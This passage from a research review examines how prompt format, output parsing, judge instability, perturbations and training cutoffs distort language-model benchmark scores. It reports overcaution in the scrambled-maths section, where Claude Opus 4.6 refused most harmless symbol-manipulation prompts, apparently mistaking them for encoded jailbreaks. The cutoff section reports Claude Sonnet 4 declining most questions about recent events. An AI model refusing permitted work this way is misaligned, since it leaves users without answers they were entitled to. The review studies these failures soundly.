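So far, this report has treated a right answer that the scoring program couldn't read as the program's fault. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. Mehta gave four instruction-trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters seven question-answering tasks, with the same content in five "wrappers". One asked for just the answer and another for reasoning followed by an answer. The other three asked for structured output, such as JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Each task had 200 questions, and each model answered every question five times in each wrapper, for a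 total of 140,000 outputs.

Mehta's index is the same accuracy range that FormatSpread measures, but across wrappers instead of layouts. He also computed this range for parseability, the share of outputs from which the program could extract an answer. Averaged over the tasks, Phi-4's accuracy varied by 76 points between wrappers and its parseability by 97 points. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model, the ranges were 2.4 and 0.3 points.

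Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and parseability correlated at 0.825. After Mehta adjusted for all three factors, a 10-point drop in parseability still went with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy. Part of this link is automatic because the program scored every unreadable output as wrong, so accuracy could never exceed parseability. Even so, the low scores came largely from outputs the program couldn't read rather than from readable wrong answers.

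The experiment also made some failures likely. Mehta limited every output to 24 tokens, even when the wrapper included an instruction to reason first, so a model that reasoned for more than a sentence or so would have reached the limit before answering. His figures are therefore a poor guide to how well these models reason under different layouts.

Phi-4 began 85% of its JSON replies with a code fence, the marks that make a chat window display text as code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. A person could easily have found the answers, and one extra line in the program could have removed the fence. But the prompt had explicitly told the model not to use these marks.

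Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. As a measure of how much science Phi-4 knows, 0.7% is far too low. But if a company feeds the replies straight into an ordering system that accepts only plain JSON, a code fence breaks the system however good the reply's contents are, so the model's sensitivity to format is a real defect. Mehta recommends constraining generation so that the model can choose only tokens that fit the required format. This can guarantee valid JSON, but not a correct answer.

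Some outputs are failures whether a person or a program reads them. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested small models that had to turn clinical notes into structured records. When the program found no record to extract, it was usually because the model had repeated itself endlessly. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) includes a hand check of 500 responses, of which the program could not read 1.3%. These had contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, or endless repetition. The researchers rightly blamed the models for these failures but left them out of the accuracy figures, which overstates the accuracy of a model that fails in this way. Reporting accuracy alongside the share of responses the program could read avoids having to choose between counting such failures as wrong answers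 and leaving them out.

### Are the judges stable?

Replacing a pattern with a judge helps only if the judge's verdicts are reliable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to choose the better of two good responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that task, even though the wording of the request stayed the same. An equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in five of only 20 cases (ten tasks with two judges). Yagubyan also deliberately picked responses of similar quality, which made the choices hard.

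In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from this background noise. They gave 25 judges two equivalent instructions for each of 880 items, and issued each instruction twice. One instruction might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". To measure the effect of rewording, they took how often a judge agreed with itself when the same instruction was repeated and subtracted how often it agreed with itself across the two instructions.

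Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. It lowered agreement by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. Once they allowed for models from the same developer tending to behave alike, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold. Much of the coherence effect came from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for a judge's ratings to differ. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

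A judge can lose little agreement when its instructions are reworded and still be unreliable. On coherence, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both instructions for 62% of the summaries, only 5 points less than when it saw the same instruction twice. Its ratings were already so inconsistent under identical instructions that rewording could lower agreement only a little further.

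A scoring mistake can easily look like prompt sensitivity, as it did in an earlier version of the benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version partly because one instruction asked whether a text contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other instructions. Judges that answered both kinds of instruction correctly were counted as inconsistent.

These findings weaken the case made by Hua and colleagues less than they might seem to, because the judges in *JudgeSense* had no answer key. Deciding whether a reply matches a known correct answer is usually much easier than rating coherence. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, the judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' on five of the six benchmarks, but less closely on questions about stories. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge also left nearly all the results unchanged. The one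 notable exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did. Hua and colleagues changed the judge but did not test rewordings of its instructions, so their experiment does not show how much the wording matters when the judge has the correct answer.

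## Have size, reasoning and training made models less sensitive to prompts?

Larger models usually lose less accuracy than smaller ones when a prompt changes. Their advantage is large when stray marks are added around a question and much smaller when there are typing errors inside it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, with six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have since had successors, so their scores are better evidence of the trend than of how sensitive current models are.

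The researchers, most of them at Meta, made four kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes included typos, missing small words such as "the", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Added text gave the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase. The fourth kind was rewording by GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it found only five that had lost something needed for the answer. Human experts agreed with its verdicts 94% of the time on a smaller sample.

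### Difficult questions and changing answers

Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from answers that flip between prompts. They do this by splitting the variance in two. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

Var(Y) = Var over questions (mean of Y across prompts) + Mean over questions (variance of Y across prompts)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when answers to the same question change from prompt to prompt.

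Suppose a test has two questions and four prompts. The model answers question A correctly under all four prompts and question B under two. It is right six times out of eight, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Its accuracy is 1 on A and 0.5 on B, each 0.25 away from the overall 0.75, so the part of the variance due to difficulty is 0.25² = 0.0625. Its scores on A don't vary, while those on B have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the part due to prompts is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The two parts add up to the total of 0.1875.

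The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, or two thirds in this example. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

These scores are easy to misread, because a share can be large when the total is tiny. A strong model that always answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right under half the prompts has a brittleness score of 51%. A weaker model that is always right on 50 questions, always wrong on 40 and right under half the prompts on the last 10 scores only 10%, although it has five times as many unstable answers.

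Guessing also raises the score, because a model that doesn't know the answer will be right under some prompts and wrong under others on almost every question. This may be why prompts accounted for more than half of the variance on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that the models have become about as competent as each other on GPQA and MMLU, so they differ mainly in robustness. That seems more plausible for MMLU, which is much easier than GPQA.

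They also ran each prompt only once, so the part they attribute to the prompt includes any random variation between runs, and they describe their figure as an upper bound. The loss of accuracy is more useful than the brittleness score for comparing large and small models.

### Large and small models

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column gives the average loss across the four kinds. None of the prompts contained solved examples.

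| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
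| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, is "qualitatively similar" to that of smaller open-weight models. The table supports this for word-level changes. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and the other models' scores by between 7.1 and 9.3. The small differences in the word-level column are also uncertain, because they depend on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the likely range was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

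Raw losses can be misleading when models start from very different scores. On the stretched, logarithmic scale from the image studies, the worst word-level loss is between about 0.30 and 0.45 for all eight models. The smallest Llama model loses 0.40 and Claude loses 0.35, a small difference.

However, each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo, which is far more typos than a hurried user would usually make. A person could probably still work out the question, but perhaps more slowly and with more mistakes, and nobody measured how well people did. The losses therefore reflect both brittleness and a harder reading task. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos given to two of the larger open-weight models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased.

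Padding gives a quite different result. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.9 for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. Some of Llama's loss probably comes from answers the scoring program couldn't read, since it accepted only a letter inside a particular pair of tags. With solved examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks lowered Llama's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below chance.

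Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences in training data and methods. Among the Llama 3.1 models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters halved the average loss. Llama 3.3, a later 70-billion-parameter model, did a little better still, so size is not the only thing that matters. Among the Qwen 3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more on average than the 4-billion-parameter one, but only because of the padding column. Averaged over the other three columns, the loss falls slightly as the Qwen models get larger, from 3.7 to 3.4 to 3.0 points.

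Tests with images also give mixed results. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compares larger and smaller models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, under many prompt formats. Accuracy deviated by 7.1 points across formats for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and by 2.6 for the 32-billion-parameter version. In the Gemma 3 family, the deviation rose with size, from 3.9 points for a smaller model to 5.9 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Accuracy still varied substantially for versions of GPT-5.2.

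In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5's accuracy barely changed when the questions were padded, but it fell more than any other model's when GPT-4o reworded them. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting that many evaluators use to save money, and warn that it may do better with more. Qwen 3 32B beat both commercial models on the original questions, which also suggests that they were not performing at their best. The table may therefore understate how robust the commercial models are in the settings that people choose for difficult work.

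The effects can be much larger outside multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the changes into their code, producing names such as "numbe r", which stopped the programs from running. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence of sensitivity to harmless changes in prompts, because a space inside a name in a program isn't harmless. On school maths problems, where this issue doesn't arise, padding lowered Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama's by only 4.5 points. Added text raised Llama's score by 11.8 points.

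Such uneven effects can still affect comparisons between models. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Adding spaces around punctuation usually changed the order little (average rank correlation 0.91), but padding with line breaks lowered the correlation to 0.63.

### Scrambled maths problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much stranger changes and found a wide gap between the best commercial models and open-weight ones. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and disguised them in 13 ways. One disguise reverses the letters of every word, another writes the problem in a zigzag over several rows, and a third interleaves the letters of two different problems. A short program can undo each disguise exactly, so the mathematics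 stays the same.

For every change except the simplest, which put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, the prompt described the change and instructed the model to recover the original problem before solving it. The eight models answered each problem 8 or 16 times.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models did far worse on many of the disguises, with Qwen3-30B losing 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%. Even changing the direction of the text could lower accuracy. When the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of them and Qwen 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen about 1%.

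Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. People sometimes encode forbidden requests to get around a model's rules, and Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as such an attempt. Like a wrong answer, a refusal leaves the user without a solution, but it doesn't show whether the model could have decoded the text.

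These results measure whether a model can carry out an unfamiliar decoding procedure and then solve a hard problem. They are weak evidence about natural distribution shift, because ordinary users don't write maths problems in a zigzag. All the models did fairly well on the changes closest to ordinary language, such as double negatives and swapping one defined term for another. They did worst when the disguise split words into separate letters, which also splits the tokens that models normally receive.

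The limit on output length may also have contributed. Golikov and colleagues stopped every answer at 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as wrong. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and solved none. With an average so close to the limit, many of its attempts must have reached it, although Golikov and colleagues describe long, unproductive loops that a higher limit might not have fixed.

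### Does reasoning effort explain the difference?

The commercial models look much more robust in this benchmark than in *Brittlebench*. One obvious difference is that GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning effort here, whereas GPT-5 ran at its lowest in *Brittlebench*. But reasoning at length evidently wasn't enough for the open-weight models that failed on the scrambled problems, since they too were trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.

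Romanou and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used original questions and versions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Without the instruction, the changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points. Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.4 points, or about a seventh.

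Even that small benefit may come from reasoning making the model more accurate in general, rather than protecting it specifically against altered prompts. Without step-by-step reasoning, the altered prompts raised the share of wrong answers from 8.0% to 10.8%, a 35% increase. With reasoning, they raised it from 7.0% to 9.4%, a 34% increase.

The comparison left out questions for which the scoring program could not find an answer. In the main experiment, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. Some of that drop may therefore have come from answers the program could not read, although differences in how the two analyses combine the benchmarks could also contribute.

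When the question contained errors, GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the quality of Claude's reasoning two to three points lower on a 100-point scale, and answers with lower-rated reasoning were more often wrong. Romanou and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning helps only if changes to the prompt don't disrupt it. Their data fit this explanation, but a hard question could also lead to both poor reasoning and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

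Telling a model to think step by step is also a weaker intervention than setting a model trained to reason to high effort. A better test would give one model the same altered questions at several effort settings, but neither benchmark does this. High effort may therefore account for much of GPT-5.4's success, but the evidence from Claude gives little reason to expect that reasoning alone would remove the effect of typos.

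The amount of reasoning a model does can depend on the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 24,180 tokens of reasoning under normal conditions and 11,876 when the prompt included a long stretch of irrelevant text. An instruction to use maximum effort raised these figures to 27,525 and 13,494, but the irrelevant text still cut the reasoning by 51%. Shorter reasoning isn't always worse, but someone who relies on long reasoning to make up for a messy prompt may get less of it if the prompt includes irrelevant text.

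Golikov and colleagues found a related weakness when they gave models several unrelated, unscrambled maths problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it appeared alone, while the commercial models were less affected. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next. In the smaller open-weight models that they could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers went to the earlier problems during work on the last one. Golikov and colleagues argue that this attention causes the errors, but they did not test whether removing it restored accuracy.

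Comparisons between models still depend on the prompt, even after reasoning training. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven open-weight configurations with three prompt styles and found that the ranking changed with the style. However, some of the failures occurred because the scoring program could not extract the answer.

### Required output formats

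Mehta's JSON scores combined unreadable replies with wrong answers. But in the main experiments of *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), every reply that the models completed without an error was readable, so lower scores meant wrong answers. Some models still got much worse at mathematics when they had to write their solutions in JSON.

Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. The simplest prompt asked the model to think step by step and give a number. The JSON prompt had long instructions that required separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. The length of these instructions alone might have hurt performance, so Fan also wrote a version that asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

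| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku solved as many problems as Sonnet when both could write freely, but its accuracy fell 36 points when it had to reply in JSON, while Sonnet's hardly fell. Most of Haiku's loss occurred because Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy with JSON rose to 84.0%, leaving a gap of 4.7 points. On problems that both models solved, Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet 94.

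That explanation does not apply to GPT-4o-mini, which never reached the limit. Raising the limit improved its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. It also wrote more tokens in JSON than when it reasoned freely, so it wasn't just leaving out steps. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks competes with the mathematics, and that a model close to the limit of its ability has no capacity left for both. On easy school maths, where all four models scored at least 90% with free reasoning, using JSON changed scores by no more than 4 points.

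Two further experiments support this account. When Fan shortened the JSON instructions to ask for one reasoning field and an answer, the loss disappeared for all four models. When the prompt kept the long format but told the model to solve the problem in ordinary text first, Haiku recovered 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 87%. The reasoning has to come before the answer to help, because a model produces text from left to right and can't use steps it hasn't written yet. GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON contained only an answer field and 59% when it also contained a reasoning field.

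It is less certain whether the strongest models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems with free reasoning and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems and could be chance (p = 0.09). The gap narrowed to 2.3 points with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it starts the visible reply. This would be expected if the harm comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, but the improvement amounts to only a few problems.

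Some of the results behind Sonnet's apparent immunity also did not repeat. In a later rerun of the long JSON condition, its accuracy was 60% and then 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan blames changes in Anthropic's service, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. A change that affected only the long JSON prompts would itself be a kind of sensitivity to format. Whatever the cause, someone running a product on such a model might find that a prompt that worked one month fails the next.

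### Training on several forms of the same question

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when a question's form changes. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each form. They counted a form as solved if the model answered at least two of its three wordings correctly. They measured robustness as the number of questions solved in all four forms divided by the number solved in at least one.

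Before training, GLM4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one form but only 12.1% in all four, so its robustness was 0.16. After training on all four forms, those shares rose to 92.2% and 19.6%, and robustness rose to 0.21. More training on multiple-choice questions alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the share solved in all four forms at 12.1%.

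Rewriting only 30% of the training questions gave Liu and colleagues about three quarters of the gain from rewriting all of them, measured by questions solved in all four forms. They chose the questions on which the untrained model's results differed most between forms, but choosing at random worked nearly as well, and slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B.

The larger models were more robust without this training than the smaller ones were with it. GLM4-32B had a robustness of 0.29 before training, compared with 0.21 for the 9-billion-parameter model after it. Training still helped the larger model, raising its robustness to 0.33. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.21 without the training, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.10 before it and 0.15 after. These comparisons agree with the Llama results in *Brittlebench*, where more parameters helped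 but a large gap remained.

The measure is strict, but it also reflects how hard each form is. A true/false question offers two choices and an open question none, so a model can get half the true/false questions right by guessing. The questions "solved in at least one form" therefore include many lucky guesses, which lower the robustness ratio. Failing the open form may also mean that the model never knew the answer, not that the form confused it. The rise in questions solved in all four forms is more convincing than the ratio. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, however, the trained GLM4-9B improved by only 0.1 to 1.2 points depending on the form, so most of the benefit may be limited to questions like those in the training data.

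Sadrieh tried to solve a more technical problem with varying the wording of an instruction during training. For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, which is used to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. Different wordings of the same example can push a parameter in opposite directions. In one model with a billion parameters, this happened between at least two wordings for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

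Sadrieh's method, adapted from techniques for merging separately trained models, keeps only the adjustments in the dominant direction. Suppose training on three wordings produces changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 to the same parameter. Ordinary training would average them to +0.2, while Sadrieh's method discards the negative one and averages the other two to +0.45. Before this step, the method also removes the smallest adjustments or, in another version, a random selection.

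Sadrieh measured success by how much each question's score varied between wordings, because a model rarely has one wording that is best for everything. On 11 tasks that had not appeared in training, an average of 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst wordings was not explained by some wordings being better overall. Choosing a single good wording can't remove that part, since the wording that helps with one question hurts with another. The share was smaller in the larger model of each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen, but Sadrieh had also trained the large and small models by different methods.

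In the models whose parameters Sadrieh retrained in full, which have only 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, the method nearly halved the variance between wordings with little loss of accuracy. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical variation in a question's score fell by somewhat less than 30%. Mixing many wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy, but neither this nor adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs reliably made answers to individual questions more consistent.

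## How fast do models get worse after their training data ends, and do larger ones age more slowly?

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training while the world keeps changing, so the model tends to do worse on newer material. How quickly it gets worse depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, out-of-date models were 6% to 16% worse at predicting news and scientific text from the next two years. Knowledge of particular news events can fall almost to zero for events after the training data ends.

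The speeds differ so much partly because "temporal drift" covers four different things. Suppose a model's training data ended in September 2017, a month before Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand. By early 2018 the language of the news has changed. "Ardern" is now a common word, and "Novichok", the name of a nerve agent, soon will be. A fact has changed too, because "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" has a new answer and the training data contains only the old one. The training data has no answer to "Who was poisoned with Novichok in March 2018?", because the poisoning happened after the data ended. And if someone asks in 2018 who will win New Zealand's next election, the model has to predict the future, so newer training data could improve its answer but couldn't make it certain.

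These problems need different remedies. A newspaper article in the prompt can supply the new prime minister's name, but no article from 2018 contains the result of a later election. Many tests mix the four, and the same question may call for memory in one model and prediction in another if their cutoffs differ. (A model may also give an old answer although it knows the new one, which is a separate problem.)

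### When does a model's knowledge end?

Researchers need a starting date to measure ageing, and the cutoff that a developer reports is often a poor one. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how to find the effective cutoff without seeing the training data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's versions best.

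For three families of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the method gave a date of March 2020. This matches the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, which its makers included three times. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl made in 2023 still picks up many pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier. Second, the programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, such as in spacing. RedPajama's data included a fresh copy of Wikipedia, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

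This method shows which version of an article a model knows best, but a model that knows the 2019 version best may still know a good deal about 2022. Asking about events is a more direct test. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, and checked them by hand to exclude anything predictable, such as the date of a public holiday. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which a model's average score shifted.

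OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a reported cutoff of July 2024, but its average score dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 has a reported cutoff of January 2025, and its average score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a double break may reflect separate phases of training, but their results give some reason to doubt this. Eleven models from nine developers had their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine developers finished a phase of training on data that ended in the same week. A shared cause seems more likely, perhaps a change in the questions or in the amount of news text available on the web.

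Refusals also complicate the test, because a model that declines to answer scores nothing even if it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, was asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no record of a meeting, but gave the correct date, 15 November, when the system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023. The model may have guessed, since by October the press was already discussing a visit, but a reported cutoff evidently doesn't guarantee that the training data included nothing later. The cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while the human preferences used in post-training come from later months. Paleka and colleagues recommend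 leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the first test question.

A graph of accuracy against months since the reported cutoff will therefore be blurred around its starting point.

### Comparing old and new models on the same text

A model may also do worse on later text because that text is harder. For instance, news articles are longer in some months than in others, and this alone raises perplexity. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by training two models for each comparison. The "time-stratified" model was trained only on documents written up to September 2017. The control model was trained on an equal amount of text that included documents from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, which neither had seen. Since the models had the same design and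 the same amount of training data, the difference in their performance came from the age of the data.

| Test documents | Control's training data from 2018–19 | Control perplexity | Time-stratified perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (CustomNews) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts (arXiv) | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

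On all three collections, the gap widened as the test documents got further from 2017. CustomNews had the largest gap, but its control model also received the largest share of fresh text, so the figures don't show that its articles changed faster than those in the other collections.

The time-stratified model had most trouble with names and numbers, and it fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were common in the test documents but rare or absent in the older training data. The model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 overall. But it adapted quickly within an article. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared and 76 the second time, provided the first appearance was still within the text the model could use.

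They also tested changed facts, with 438 questions of the form "Who is the [government role] of [country] in [month and year]?" The earlier a model's training data ended, the fewer questions about 2019 it answered correctly. But when the model was given the relevant article, having training data that ended a year earlier made no difference. On 10,000 questions about 2009 news stories, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

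When the time-stratified model continued training on new documents as they arrived, it needed only about a week's worth of data to overtake the control on scientific abstracts. On WMT news, continued training lowered perplexity by 40% on the newly common words but by only about 1% overall. The updated model also got worse at predicting old text.

### Models trained on a single year

The models in that experiment were trained on decades of text at once, so they can't be used to measure how much one year's text helps with another's. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate model on text from each year from 2013 onwards.

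They used three large collections of web text used for pretraining, and first checked how the text had changed. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. Some of this change reflects what was collected rather than how people write. The biggest jump came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more of the web and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text that appears to come from language models increased sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the other trends had started long before.

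Each model had 411 million parameters and learned from 8.2 billion tokens, all from one year of one collection. Thomas and colleagues then measured every model's loss on text from every year, where loss is the average −log p that pretraining reduces. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on text from year *s*. Their measure of ageing is the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

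Like the control model in the earlier experiment, the subtraction corrects for how hard the text is to predict. If text from 2020 is easy to predict, both losses are low and the difference isn't affected. Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.3 on text from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 3.2, so the excess loss is 0.1. Because perplexity is the exponential of loss, the older model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

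In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years moved apart. It was also higher when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later year's text than in the reverse case. Users face this harder case, because they apply models to text written after the training data.

One possible explanation comes from the mathematics of prediction. Imagine that a single word, say "COVID", makes up 1 word in 10,000 in an early year and 1 in 100 in a later one, and that nothing else changes. A model that has learned the early frequencies perfectly has an excess loss on the later text of

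0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.036

per word. For a model that has learned the later frequencies and has to predict the early text, the same calculation gives about 0.009, a quarter as much. Underestimating a word that turns up often costs more than overestimating one that seldom does. A word that went out of use would have the opposite effect, so this accounts for the asymmetry only if web text gains words faster than it loses them. That is plausible, since old pages stay online, but Thomas and colleagues did not test it.

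Commercial models learn from many years of text, so excess loss between single years doesn't tell us how fast one of them ages. Thomas and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by comparing models trained on all the text up to a given date with models trained on only the last five years of it. Training on only the recent text usually gave lower perplexity on the following year's general web pages and medical papers, but made no clear difference for arXiv papers. Thomas and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Examples from only the most recent year gave 2.6 points higher accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities than examples from all previous years.

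### A fixed model on questions from different years

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of a current commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, without search tools and with reasoning switched off. The two tests they report in most detail gave opposite results.

In the first test, the model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper with the citations blanked out and must match each blank to one of the paper's cited works, using their titles and abstracts. Accuracy declined between papers from 2012 and papers from 2025. This may be a sign of ageing, but the task also gets harder if later papers cite more works, because the model chooses among all the usable works in a paper's reference list. Thomas and colleagues did not hold the number of candidates constant.

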